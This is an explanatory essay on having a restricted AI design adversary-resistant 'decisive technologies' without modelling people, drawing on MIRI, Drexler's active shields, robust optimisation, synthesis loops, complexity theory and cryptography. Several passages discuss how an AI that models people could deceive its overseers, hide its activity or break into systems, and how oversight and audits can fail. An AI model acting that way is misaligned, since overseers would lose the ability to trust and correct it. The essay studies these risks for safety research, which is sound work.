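# Designing technology that withstands adversaries without letting the designing AI model them

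## Why keep the designing AI from modelling adversaries

Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI expect an "acute risk period", a stretch of years in which a single AI project could do irreversible damage through carelessness or malice. Several of their ideas for getting through this period depend on a new technology that would end it, for instance by making dangerous AI projects easy to find or impossible to run. An AI would do much of the design work. Some of these researchers would like that AI to know as little as possible about minds, because an AI that understands people well can also deceive them. But a technology that stops people from doing what they want will have opponents, and its designer apparently has to take them into account.

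### The acute risk period and how it might end

*Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, uses the phrase more broadly, for the whole period of history in which humans are able to destroy civilization, by nuclear war as well as by AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, focused on the danger from AI when it reasoned backwards from a good outcome (MIRI, 2017). It argued that people would need a long stable period to work out what a good future looks like. They can't have one while artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do science as well as people can, threatens catastrophe within decades, because irreversible decisions made under such time pressure tend to go badly. The acute risk therefore has to end first, which MIRI expected to require a "risk-mitigating technology". It thought the most likely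 way to get one soon enough was to have an early AGI do a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks as part of the development. MIRI wanted the system to have only the capabilities needed for those tasks, since every further capability makes it harder to align, that is, to get it to do what its developers intend.

*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* describes this as what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well, though some readers took it for MIRI's own plan. MIRI's priorities have since changed, and its 2024 communications strategy aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The older sketch is still useful for how it divides the work, with people choosing what to build and an AI working out how.

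An action that ends the acute risk period would be a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, reserves the term for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately narrow because almost any project can claim some relevance to the fate of the world. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis don't qualify, since the world would be in the same danger afterwards. The article compares AI research to dealing from a deck with a few aces, where red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are fatal ones. Dealing one per cent more slowly makes no important difference. Preventing any ace from ever coming up would be "astronomically significant", the article's wider term, but not necessarily good. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. A decisive technology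 is one meant to end the acute risk period, and it deserves the name only if using it would be a pivotal act.

Arbital describes the central problem of relying on a limited AI as finding a pivotal act that the AI can perform without doing certain other things, where that restriction makes it far safer to build. The AI must also be useful, since a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe but no help. In one example close to the idea discussed here, developers bar an AI from modelling human minds in any detail, but it can still build machinery at the molecular scale. It designs a device for scanning human brains and running them as software, without simulating whole brains as test cases. Its operators then run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them about 27 years of work on AI alignment per calendar day.

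Nobody resists the scanner in this example. It has to work against nature, which doesn't adapt in response. Another candidate in the same article, an AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, would have to work against people.

### Active shields and the people who would want to beat them

Eric Drexler made an early proposal of this second sort in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected engineers to develop assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule and can copy themselves. He argued that bans and secrecy could only delay the day when somebody built a dangerous replicator. To prepare for that day, he proposed an "active shield", an automated defence made of tiny machines that would hunt down hostile replicators much as white blood cells hunt down bacteria. He preferred this to a fixed wall because he thought no fixed wall would hold against large-scale,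 organized malice.

Ordinary engineering has to cope with nature and clumsy users, but Drexler wrote that a shield has to cope with every threat that "intelligent forces can design and build" in the circumstances. He proposed developing one through a contest in which engineers, hackers, biologists and automated engineering systems would build threats and shields inside sealed laboratories and set them against each other. The only limits would be the starting conditions, the laws of nature and the laboratory walls. He compared this to running both sides of an arms race in miniature. His precedent was EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had used to evolve winning fleets for a naval war game. If automated engineering ran a million times faster than human engineering, a year might be enough to explore what is physically possible and build a shield against all of it.

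That hope is very optimistic, and it depends on Drexler's assumption that the leading power would use its temporary advantage to keep every rival from catching up. The shield would then have to withstand only what attackers could gather in secret within the protected territory, rather than the resources of half a continent. In security engineering, this assumption would be part of a threat model, a written statement of what adversaries are assumed to know, want and be able to do. If it is wrong, the shield may fail even though its designers made no technical mistake.

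People try to defeat a shield because it takes something away from them. Drexler noted that attempts to suppress nanotechnology and AI would run against the vital interests of researchers, corporations, military establishments and medical patients, and a decisive technology aimed at dangerous AI projects would presumably meet similar resistance. He hoped that good design could weaken the motive to defeat a shield. In a version for space, the shield would fire only at massive flights of missiles and would be unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, so it would protect both sides and threaten neither. This might well reassure a nervous government, but someone who wants to launch the missiles would still have a reason to defeat the shield.

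An adversary here is any person, state or AI that tries to defeat the technology, and a countermeasure is anything the adversary does to defeat it. Countermeasures come in roughly four kinds, and Drexler's chapters include an example of each.

Detection means finding out that the technology exists, or where it is and how it works. Drexler doubted that the democracies could make a major strategic breakthrough in perfect secrecy, because it would involve too many people for too many years. He assumed the Soviet leadership would learn of the effort. Detection does no damage by itself, but it gives the adversary time to prepare the other three.

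An adversary can evade the technology instead of attacking it, by working where it doesn't reach, such as in a hidden laboratory. Inspectors can limit the size of a secret nuclear force because reactors and weapons systems are fairly large. Replicators are microscopic and AI software is intangible, so Drexler asked how anyone could be sure that some hacker in a basement wasn't close to a breakthrough. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a later treatment of active shields, runs into the same difficulty. Monitors would have to watch molecular processes in small laboratories full of general-purpose equipment to tell dangerous biotechnology from harmless, and theancillary surveillance this requires is on a scale that *Defend Against Physical Threats* presents as appalling.

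Disabling means attacking the technology or the project behind it. Drexler feared that opponents who learned of a secret programme might strike "while they still could". The Foresight Institute writers fear the same response to attempts at a world government. They also warn of capture, since an attacker could take over a defence with one controller by seizing that controller. They propose a shield of many parts that monitor one another, so that the rest can overpower any part that goes rogue.

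An adversary can also outlast the technology. Drexler considered having the leading power destroy its records of how it made the first assemblers. He concluded that this would only delay others, because the desire for power would drive them to rediscover the method. Worldwide policing might stop them for longer, but he doubted that people would stay perfectly vigilant forever.

These four questions require different kinds of knowledge. How small a laboratory can be and still produce a working replicator is a question for chemists. Whether the Soviet leadership would attack on hearing of the programme depends on what a few men in Moscow believed and feared. An AI that knew nothing about minds might answer the question about laboratories very well, but it couldn't help with the one about the Soviet leadership.

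### The reasons for ignorance, and how far they reach

The case against letting the AI learn about adversaries as well as technology comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a research fellow at MIRI. By a human model they mean, roughly, anything in an AI system that represents what people prefer, how they think or how they behave. They were worried mostly about models of the people an AI is supposed to serve, so some of their reasons apply to adversaries better than others.

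Kumar and Garrabrant begin with audits. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers test it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and are well argued. If the AI has no model of people, the fact that a design looks good is decent evidence that it is good. If the AI does have such a model, it may have found a design that suits the reviewers' judgement better than it suits the city, and bad designs that look good may be easier to find than good ones. Kumar and Garrabrant express this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. The more the AI's outputs reflect the reviewers' way of judging, the less independent the audit is. They compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose score becomes a weaker measure of how well the student knows the subject. Leaving human models out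 doesn't remove the problem entirely, because developers who keep rejecting designs and debugging the system are also selecting, more weakly, for outputs that fool them.

This argument is much weaker when applied to modelling adversaries. The people who check a shield are on the designer's own side, and a model of a hostile weapons programme contains little about what would convince them. A model of a human saboteur would contain some relevant information, since saboteurs and reviewers probably share some blind spots. A model of a hostile AI would contain less.

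A system with a good psychological model of people can work out what mistakes its overseers might make or what loopholes they might overlook, and use this to hide its activity or break into systems it should leave alone. Kumar and Garrabrant think that a system that models people accurately is very close in design to one that manipulates them. If anything, this seems worse when the people modelled are adversaries, because the reason to model an opponent is to find out how to outwit him. An AI that has learned to conceal a sensor from a foreign intelligence service has learned something about concealing things from people in general, including its overseers.

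Bugs are another reason for the restriction. Developers might build a system for a bounded task and, through some error, end up with one that optimises an objective without limit. It would then be better for the objective to involve puzzles than human welfare, where a flipped sign would be about the worst error imaginable. The very worst outcomes depend on information about what people care about. A detailed model of what an enemy values and dreads contains much of that information, so modelling adversaries carries mostly the same risk.

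Kumar and Garrabrant observe that if an AI cares about its users' values, outsiders can extort things from it by threatening what the users value. This argument applies only in part to modelling adversaries, because modelling an adversary doesn't give the AI a stake in what users value. But it does let the AI understand what the adversary is threatening, and a threat has little influence on a system that can't represent the person making it.

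Their last two reasons concern what the computation might create. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be sentient and able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". This worry applies whichever side the simulated person is on, but it might be greater for models of adversaries, since the situations modelled would include capture, sabotage and war.

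The other worry is that the system may create unexpected agents. To predict what a goal-directed reasoner will do, it may search through candidate predictors that include goal-directed reasoners, and one of those may have aims of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think that modelling human preferences raises this risk only slightly, but it isn't clear that their estimate holds for adversaries. Modelling a capable opponent closely means searching for good plans against one's own side, so a design system that did this would contain a good source of hostile plans. How worrying that is depends on the model's level of detail, which nobody has measured.

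### Who then supplies the plan

The restriction limits what the AI can do, because an AI that can't consider how people will respond to its actions can't devise any plan whose success depends on their response. It can provide a narrow capability, such as a new material or a new kind of sensor, but people have to plan how to use it.

The objection also applies more generally. The space of things an AI system could do is enormous, and picking out what people want from it takes information, each bit of which halves the space. The most useful systems therefore have the most information about what people want, and with enough of that information a system understands people, even if nobody set out to model humans. A developer can give up this usefulness without being overtaken if it is far ahead of everyone else, or if strong international agreements have stopped the race. Otherwise, a competitor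 who accepts no such restriction will probably build the more useful system first.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. They write that it isn't obvious how to get to a better future from a machine that proves theorems or manufactures things atom by atom without knowing anything about people. Garrabrant later debated this with the AI researcher Rohin Shah in a conversation that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Garrabrant thought there was a moderate chance that systems that don't model people are significantly easier to align, and a small but non-negligible chance that such systems could save the world, which he considered enough to justify the research. Shah thought success with very little human modelling was much less plausible and preferred to work on human oversight, although he was happy to steer AI towards physics and engineering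 and away from sales and marketing. Their positions differed because they disagreed about oversight. Garrabrant had little hope that anyone could look inside a very capable system and distinguish honest work from manipulation, but somewhat more hope of distinguishing thoughts about physics from thoughts about people.

One answer to the objection is to accept it and have people choose the strategy, decide what the decisive technology has to do, and write the threat model. The engineering is then done by a restricted designer, an AI that designs the technology but doesn't model adversaries, perhaps because it is only allowed to model subjects on an approved list. For an active shield, the people might write that the attacker has the complete blueprints, a hidden laboratory of a certain size, say ten years, and any replicator that chemistry allows, and that the shield must still contain the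 outbreak within, say, a day. People still have to think hard about the attacker, but they do it before the AI starts work.

This moves the difficult judgement about Moscow back to human analysts, who were already making such judgements, but the AI then has no way of noticing what they forget. Keeping the AI ignorant of minds may also provide less safety than it seems to. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) that promising pivotal acts seem to require novel science and engineering, and that an AI able to do such work has to direct its own thinking strategically towards hard-to-reach results. He thinks this makes it much harder to keep the system from being strategic about the outside world too. If he is right, a restricted designer could be dangerous even if it has never modelled a human.

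A further difficulty already appears in Drexler's sealed laboratories, where somebody has to play the attacker. An AI could in principle test a shield against every replicator that the threat model allows, which looks like a search through physical objects. But predicting which replicator a hostile engineer would build, given what he has learned about the shield, looks like reasoning about a mind. Real opponents will study the finished shield and respond to it, and it is unclear from the proposal whether a designer can prepare for them with the physical search alone.

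The question is whether people can write resistance to adversaries' countermeasures into a technology's requirements so that an AI can meet those requirements without modelling adversaries, or whether meeting them forces the AI to reason about adversaries anyway. People have long built things to withstand opponents, and which answer their experience supports depends on who wrote down the threat, who reasoned about the adversary, how the designers met the requirement, and which failures the requirement did not cover.

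## What a robustness requirement says and how a designer can meet it

### Chance and intent

Drexler illustrates redundancy with a bridge that needs five cables and has ten. Suppose each cable has a 1 in 365 chance of snapping each day, and a crew replaces broken ones overnight. A bridge with only five cables would fall the first time any of them snapped, after about ten weeks on average. With ten, six have to snap on the same day. There are 210 ways of picking six cables out of ten, so if the cables fail independently, the daily probability is about 210 × (1/365)⁶, or 9 in 10¹⁴. The bridge should stand for about 31 billion years.

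A saboteur who cuts six cables in one night is certain to bring the bridge down. The spare cables protect the bridge because several cables are very unlikely to fail at the same time by chance, but a saboteur can cut them all deliberately. A storm can also break several cables together, but engineers can estimate how often bad storms come, and a weak bridge doesn't make them more frequent.

The best way to spend a limited defense budget depends on whether the threat is chance or an attacker. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares defending sites against chance with defending them against "an adverse interested party". Concentrating the money where it prevents the most damage works best against chance, while spreading it to make the most vulnerable site less vulnerable works best against an attacker.

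Suppose a designer has ten units of budget to protect two power stations. A hit on the first causes a loss of 100, less 6 for each unit spent there, and a hit on the second causes a loss of 90, less 4 for each unit. If a storm is equally likely to hit either, all ten units should go to the first station, which brings the average loss from a hit down to 65. An attacker would then choose the second station and cause a loss of 90. An even split makes the loss 70 at both, which is slightly worse against storms and much better against attackers.

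### Writing the requirement down

The even split involves no guess about which station the attacker prefers. It only assumes that he can hit either one, but not both. A robustness requirement generalises this:

There is a design such that, for every allowed countermeasure, it still works.

In logical notation this is ∃d ∀c ∈ C: W(d, c), where C is the set of countermeasures the threat model allows and W(d, c) means that design d works despite countermeasure c. If C contains every way of cutting up to six cables, a bridge with eleven meets the requirement, because at least five always remain.

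The order of the two halves matters because it is much easier to find a design for each countermeasure separately than to find one design that withstands them all. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to some other move, but no single move beats all the others. A designer who has to build first and can't rebuild after seeing the attack needs one design that withstands everything in C.

People have to decide what belongs in C and what counts as working, and they can get either decision wrong. For example, a detector of secret AI projects whose alarm is always on never misses a project, so the AI could deliver one if "working" only meant catching every project. The requirement also has to include staying silent when there is no project to find.

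The designer's promise covers only the cases in the set C. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) lists as a basic assumption of the field that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences if and only if the facts fall within the set specified in advance. The bridge's threat model includes a saboteur with a saw but not one with explosives, so the eleventh cable is not guaranteed to protect the bridge against explosives.

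### Removing the adversary by mathematics

Robust optimisation is the branch of mathematics that looks for the best design under a requirement of this form. It describes uncertainty with a set of possibilities instead of probabilities, as *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) explains. For some sets, a short calculation replaces the search through countermeasures.

Consider a remote monitoring station with three radios and four cameras. Each radio draws 1 kilowatt and each camera 2, so the station needs 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11 kilowatts. A saboteur can tamper with the equipment so that each radio draws u₁ more and each camera u₂ more. The threat model limits the size of the change, √(u₁² + u₂²), to 0.5. If the generator supplies b kilowatts, the requirement is

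(a + u)·x ≤ b for every u of length at most r,

where a = (1, 2), x = (3, 4) and r = 0.5. The dot means that you multiply the matching entries and add up the results.

Nobody can test every u, because there are infinitely many. But tampering adds u·x to the load, and for a given length of u this is largest when u points in the same direction as x. It is then r times the length of x, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The requirement is therefore equivalent to

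a·x + r|x| ≤ b.

The left side is 11 + 2.5 = 13.5, so a 14-kilowatt generator is big enough and a 13-kilowatt one isn't. The worst tampering is u = (0.3, 0.4), which also gives 3 × 1.3 + 4 × 2.4 = 13.5.

The saboteur doesn't appear in the second formula, so an AI could use it to choose the number of radios and cameras knowing only that the station requires a certain reserve of power. Gorissen and colleagues list similar replacements for sets of other shapes. For example, if the saboteur can raise each kind of draw separately by up to 0.5 kilowatts, the reserve becomes 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 3.5 kilowatts, and the 14-kilowatt generator is too small. The mathematics can't establish which of the two sets describes the saboteur correctly, because that depends on facts about the world.

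For sets with flat sides, the derivation uses duality, a theorem that turns a maximum into a minimum of the same size. The maximum is the extra load from the worst countermeasure, and the minimum is taken over a different list of numbers, usually called w. If any w gives a value below the limit, the minimum is below it too, and so is the worst extra load. The requirement on every countermeasure becomes a requirement that a suitable w exists, so a computer can search for the design and w together. The w it finds is a certificate that no allowed tampering will overload the generator.

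This works best when the problem is as simple as adding up loads. According to *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, the robust version of an easy problem may be hard, although several widely used classes of problem stay easy. A technology whose behaviour depends on complicated software or chemistry will rarely have such a formula.

### Limits that bind every adversary

A designer can also rely on limits that no adversary can overcome. Cutting six of the eleven cables leaves five, no matter who cuts them. Physics sets limits too. A hidden data centre that consumes 100 megawatts gives off 100 megawatts of heat, whatever its owner wants or believes. Cryptographers use a less certain kind of limit. They prove that breaking their cipher would require solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

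A physical law is useful because it holds even for adversaries nobody has thought of, including AIs much cleverer than the designer. But it usually covers only part of the requirement. Conservation of energy guarantees that the computers produce heat, but their owner may release it into a river or spread the computers over a thousand buildings. The designer still needs a formula or a search to determine whether a satellite would detect the heat.

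### Searching for countermeasures that break the design

When neither a formula nor a law settles the matter, the designer can alternate between proposing a design and looking for a countermeasure that breaks it. Computer scientists call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

Suppose the police have two detectors to put on the roads between a border and a city, and they want every smuggler to pass at least one. Two towns, North and South, lie in between. One road runs from the border to each town, one from each town to the city, and one between the towns.

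A program starts by guessing two roads to block, border–North and North–South. It then searches the map for a route that avoids both, and finds the one from the border through South to the city. The next design has to block that route, so the program tries border–North and South–city. A smuggler can still go from the border to South, across to North and on to the city, so the third design has to block both routes. The program proposes the two roads that leave the border, finds no way round them, and stops.

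The same procedure can show that a task is impossible. Given only one detector, the program would put it on the border–South road, the only road those two routes share. A smuggler could then go through North. No single road lies on all three routes, so one detector can't be enough.

*Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) sets out this loop for any requirement of the form "exists, for all". Each new candidate must meet the requirement on every counterexample found so far, and if no candidate can, there is no solution. The list of counterexamples can stay short even when there are infinitely many possibilities. In a small example from *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020), the program searches for a function g for which g(x) + 1 is above zero at every real number x. It tries g(x) = x, which fails at x =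 −1. It then tries g(x) = x², which passes at x = −1, and the check confirms that it passes everywhere else. Gorissen and colleagues recommend nearly the same procedure, which they call the "adversarial approach", for problems with no convenient formula, and report that it often needs only a few rounds.

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) divides the work between a learner, which proposes designs, and an oracle, which answers the learner's queries. The learner gets information about the specification only through these answers. This suits a restricted designer because the part that invents designs never has to see the threat model, though a person or another system must still answer the queries.

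The loop also has weaknesses. It must eventually stop if there are finitely many possible designs, but Jha and Seshia show that it may never stop if there are infinitely many. They also assume that the oracle always answers correctly. A checker that overlooks a countermeasure will approve a bad design, and the loop makes this more likely because the learner keeps proposing designs until one passes, either because it is sound or because the checker misses its flaw. Kumar and Garrabrant had the same worry about developers who keep rejecting designs until they see one they like.

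### Why this is hard in general

Many hard problems have solutions that are easy to check. Finding a delivery route under 500 kilometres that visits forty towns may take a long time, but anyone can add up the distances on a proposed route. Computer scientists call the class of problems with quickly checkable solutions NP. A solution to a robustness requirement is often harder to check, because you have to rule out every countermeasure to the proposed design, which can be a hard search in itself. Requirements of the form "there exists a design that withstands all countermeasures" belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most experts believe is larger than NP.

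In a standard example, Bob is looking for a large clique, a group of points in a network that are all directly connected to each other. Alice moves first and may delete a few points to stop him. Finding a large clique is among the hardest problems in NP, and checking Alice's choice means showing that no large clique remains. Grüne and Wulf (2023), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems*, proved that adding an opponent to a hard problem normally makes it harder in this way. They placed more than 70 such problems among the hardest in Σ₂ᵖ or in the class above it. If Σ₂ᵖ contains problems harder than any in NP, as experts believe, nobody can write these 70 problems as integer programs of reasonable size, so the software that industry uses for hard planning problems doesn't apply directly.

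Grüne and Wulf mention a puzzle from voting theory to show that the difficulty is also practical. The puzzle is to find the smallest number of weighted voting rules that together reproduce the system the Council of the European Union used when it had 28 members. The data fit on one page, but in 2020 mathematicians knew only that the answer lay between 8 and 25. A proposed set of rules has to agree with the real system on every possible coalition, and 28 states can form 268 million of them.

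The problem gets even harder if the defender can respond to the attack. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024) includes a game in which the defender vaccinates some points of a network, the attacker infects others, and the defender then protects some of the rest to contain the spread. The requirement now has the form "exists, for all, exists", and the problem is among the hardest in the next class up. *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem* (2020) relates this game to a defender-attacker-defender framework developed to protect critical infrastructure. Grüne, Johannes and colleagues (2026), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems*, showed that for a large family of problems, each additional move puts the problem one class higher. If the number of moves can grow with the problem,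 the problems are among the hardest in PSPACE, the class of everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A shield that its makers keep patching while attackers keep adapting looks more like this last case than like the bridge.

These results are about the hardest problems in each family, and some long contests are easy to solve. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) describes one in which an attacker starts with a number of pieces at the bottom of a ladder. Each turn he divides them into two groups, the defender destroys one group, and the other moves up a rung. The attacker wins if any piece reaches the top. Suppose the ladder has ten rungs and the defender chooses by tossing a coin. Each piece then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the top, so with 1,000 pieces the expected number of arrivals is below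 one. This means no attacking strategy is certain to beat the coin. One of the players must be able to force a win, and since the attacker can't, the defender can.

The winning rule is also simple. The defender doubles a piece's danger rating for each rung it has climbed and always destroys the group with the higher total, whatever the attacker is thinking. A sensible designer would look for technologies with this kind of structure and accept a somewhat worse design if it is much easier to check.

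Sometimes there won't be one, and the full search will be impractical. The designer would then be tempted to test only the countermeasures that somebody is likely to try. That would require judging what people are likely to do, even though the requirement doesn't mention people.

### What an adaptive adversary changes

An adaptive adversary chooses a countermeasure after studying the finished design. If the design withstands every countermeasure in C, it withstands whichever one he picks from C, so studying the design doesn't help him. A saboteur who can cut at most six of the bridge's cables will leave at least five intact, even if he has studied the blueprints for ten years.

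An adversary makes a great difference when the designer has covered only part of C. If the police test their detectors against a thousand routes from old cases, a smuggler who knows where the detectors are will look for a route that isn't among the thousand. A pass rate of 99.9 per cent is good evidence about smugglers who choose their routes at random, but a smuggler who searches needs to find only one route that the detectors miss.

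Studying the design may also lead the adversary outside C. A smuggler who notices that all the detectors are on roads may cut a track through the forest. The threat model can allow for this by describing the smuggler's means instead of his actions, for example "any route, including a track that twenty people could clear in a month". C then includes routes that don't exist yet, although someone still has to think of the possibility that he will create one.

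When a design involves chance, the threat model has to state both what the adversary knows and when he learns it. A police force with one detector could toss a coin each night to decide which of the two roads from the border gets it. It would catch half the smugglers if they can't find out the result before choosing a road, and none if they can.

### Four grades of reasoning about adversaries

Methods differ in how much they require a designer to think about opponents. In the least demanding method, the designer only checks each threat on a fixed list, such as three routes that the police have on file. Worst-case search goes further and looks for the allowed countermeasure that hurts the design most, but it doesn't require the designer to consider who would choose that countermeasure or why. The program that looked for a way round the detectors used this method, and the formula for the generator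 did too, in effect.

Behavioural prediction estimates what a particular adversary will probably do. If 70 per cent of smugglers have been going through North because the road is better, a force with one detector might put it there. The prediction needs evidence about smugglers, and that evidence may go out of date as soon as they hear about the detector.

Risk analysts have debated this weakness in connection with terrorism. In its 2006 bioterrorism assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security used event trees, diagrams in which each step towards a disaster has a probability, and it treated the terrorists' own decisions as steps too. The National Research Council's 2008 review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, argues that event trees alone aren't enough to model an intelligent adversary. Rios and Rios Insua report that the field is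 divided. Ezell and colleagues defend the method, while Cox and Brown object to modelling terrorists in much the same way as random accidents. The objection seems strongest when choosing defences, because a site's chance of being attacked depends on how well defended it is. Event trees may still be useful for modelling what follows an attack, such as how far a pathogen spreads.

Reasoning strategically means considering what the adversary believes, including about the designer. Smugglers who expect a detector on the better road will take the other one, and police who expect that may move the detector. The police might also leave an empty detector box on the better road to drive smugglers towards the real detector. The box works only by influencing what smugglers believe, so a designer that can't represent beliefs has no reason to invent it. A restriction on modelling adversaries rules out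 tricks like this, along with behavioural prediction. Researchers have used patrol games to test how much a defender gains from prediction.

### Whether worst-case search already models an adversary

It isn't obvious whether the restriction rules out worst-case search. The search looks for the attack that an opponent would choose if he knew the whole design, wanted only to break it and never made a mistake. Mathematicians who study such problems describe them as games in which one player has to anticipate the other's best reply. If a program spends most of its time working out how to defeat a shield, it seems odd to insist that no adversary is involved just because the program doesn't name one. A hostile engineer would certainly find its results useful.

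But the search for the worst case doesn't have to represent anybody's beliefs, wishes or habits, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant meant by a human model. The worst extra load at the monitoring station would be the same whether an attacker or damp wiring caused it. Much of robust optimisation deals with measurement errors and uncertain demand, where there is no opponent and "adversary" is just a name for a maximum.

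This second view seems right for physical countermeasures but fails for ones that work through people. Suppose C includes any story that a smuggler might tell the officer at a detector. To find the worst story, the program has to predict which stories officers would believe. It is then searching for ways to deceive someone, which is what the restriction was supposed to keep the AI from learning.

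If the developers allow only physical countermeasures, worst-case search avoids most of the dangers that motivate the restriction. The AI gets no practice manipulating its overseers, learns little about what people value or dread, and doesn't simulate anyone who could suffer. But the search still produces hostile plans, because each counterexample is a working method for beating some version of the technology and may still work against carelessly built copies. A powerful enough search might also produce countermeasures that act on their own, such as a hostile computer program or a new replicator to use against Drexler's shield. The developers would have to contain these during testing.

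People can often keep human weaknesses out of the search by making a cruder assumption. The threat model can let the smuggler switch off any one detector, instead of describing which officers take bribes or believe stories. Every route then has to pass at least two detectors. On the map with the two towns, this takes four detectors, one on each road except the road between the towns. If the police knew that only the officer on the border–North road was corruptible, they could manage with two, on the roads into the city. Leaving the officers' characters out of the problem therefore requires two extra detectors.

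## How encryption is made secure against unknown attackers

Cryptographers have long made a blunt assumption about what attackers know instead of guessing. A cipher uses a key, a secret string of bits, to turn a message into a ciphertext that outsiders can't read. In the 19th century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Like the assumption that a smuggler can switch off any one detector, Kerckhoffs's principle is crude, but it helps because nobody has to estimate what a particular enemy has found out. A former official at the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the computer scientist Steven Bellovin that people there assumed the first unit of any new device would go to the Kremlin.

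Kerckhoffs's principle confines secrecy to the key, which is the easiest part of the system to replace. Users can change a stolen key in seconds, but replacing a design may take years. The principle also makes designers plan for an adaptive adversary from the start.

### A cipher that no computer can break

Claude Shannon worked out what perfect secrecy requires in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The one-time pad, a cipher that achieves it, is simple enough to try on a two-bit message.

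Suppose a general can send one of four orders: 00 for retreat, 01 for hold, 10 for attack by land and 11 for attack by sea. He and his officer have already tossed a coin twice to make a shared key, say 01. To encrypt an order, the general compares it with the key bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so the order 10 becomes 11. The officer compares 11 with the key in the same way and gets 10.

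An enemy who intercepts 11 can try all four keys. Key 00 gives 11, key 01 gives 10, key 10 gives 01 and key 11 gives 00, so he recovers every possible order and can't tell from the message which one was sent, however much computing power he has. If he thought beforehand that a land attack was 70 per cent likely, he should still think so, because the general had a one in four chance of sending 11 whatever the order was.

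The drawback is that the key has to be as long as the message and can't be safely reused. If the general sends 00 the next day with the same key, the ciphertext is 01. When the enemy compares 11 with 01, the key cancels out, and he learns that the two orders differ in the first bit and agree in the second.

The guarantee also covers only secrecy. An enemy who controls the line can flip the first bit of the ciphertext, so that 11 becomes 01, and the officer will read "retreat" instead of "attack by land". The pad also doesn't hide the fact that the general sent something. Shannon left out methods that hide this, such as invisible ink, because he considered concealment mainly a psychological problem. His theory therefore doesn't help a designer who wants a technology to escape detection.

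### Security as a game

Most users can't carry keys as long as everything they will ever write. An attacker with unlimited time can find a short key by trying every possibility, so the security requirement has to assume a limit on his computing power. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) showed how to state such a requirement precisely for public-key encryption, in which the receiver publishes a method that anyone can use to encrypt and keeps secret the information needed to decrypt.

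One of their examples was poker by telephone. If a cipher hides a card's full identity but reveals its suit, the game is ruined, so it isn't enough for decryption to be hard. They wanted the attacker to learn nothing at all. In its usual modern form, their definition is a game:

1. The receiver publishes her encryption method.
2. The attacker's program picks any two messages of the same length.
3. A referee tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and gives the program the ciphertext.
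4. The program guesses which message it was.

The cipher is secure if no program within the computing limit does noticeably better than blind guessing, which wins half the time. The limit allows any running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Goldwasser and Micali proved that, with such a cipher, whatever an eavesdropper could efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, he could also compute without it.

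This is a robustness requirement in which the set C of allowed countermeasures contains every program within the budget, including programs nobody has thought of yet. It rules out some designs that look sensible, such as a method that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. With such a method, the attacker can encrypt both messages himself and see which result matches, so a secure method has to use randomness.

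People still have to decide what the attacker may see and do. Goldwasser and Micali allowed only a "passive line-tapper", who listens but doesn't interfere. Later games let the attacker request encryptions of messages he chooses, or even decryptions of ciphertexts other than the one he is trying to break.

### How a proof covers attacks that nobody has invented

No designer can test a cipher against every program an attacker might use, so cryptographers use a reduction, a method for turning any program that breaks the cipher into one that solves a problem they believe to be infeasible. Goldwasser and Micali explain the idea with an earlier cipher by Michael Rabin. The receiver picks two large primes and publishes only their product, n. To send her a number, you square it, divide the result by n and send the remainder. She can find the square root because she knows the primes, and nobody knows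 a fast way to find it without them.

Suppose someone has a "magic box" that decrypts these messages. Let n = 77, and pretend its prime factors are hard to find.

1. Choose a random number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
2. Give the box 23 and ask for a square root.
3. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. The number 23 contains no hint of which one you started from, so half the time the answer will be 32 or 45.
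4. If it is 32, subtract your own number to get 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, which is one of the primes. If it is 45, the same steps give 7.
5. If the answer is 10 or 67, start again with another number.

It works because 32² and 10² leave the same remainder when divided by 77, so 77 divides 32² − 10² = (32 − 10) × (32 + 10) = 22 × 42. Neither 22 nor 42 is a multiple of 77, so one of 77's prime factors must divide 22 and the other must divide 42.

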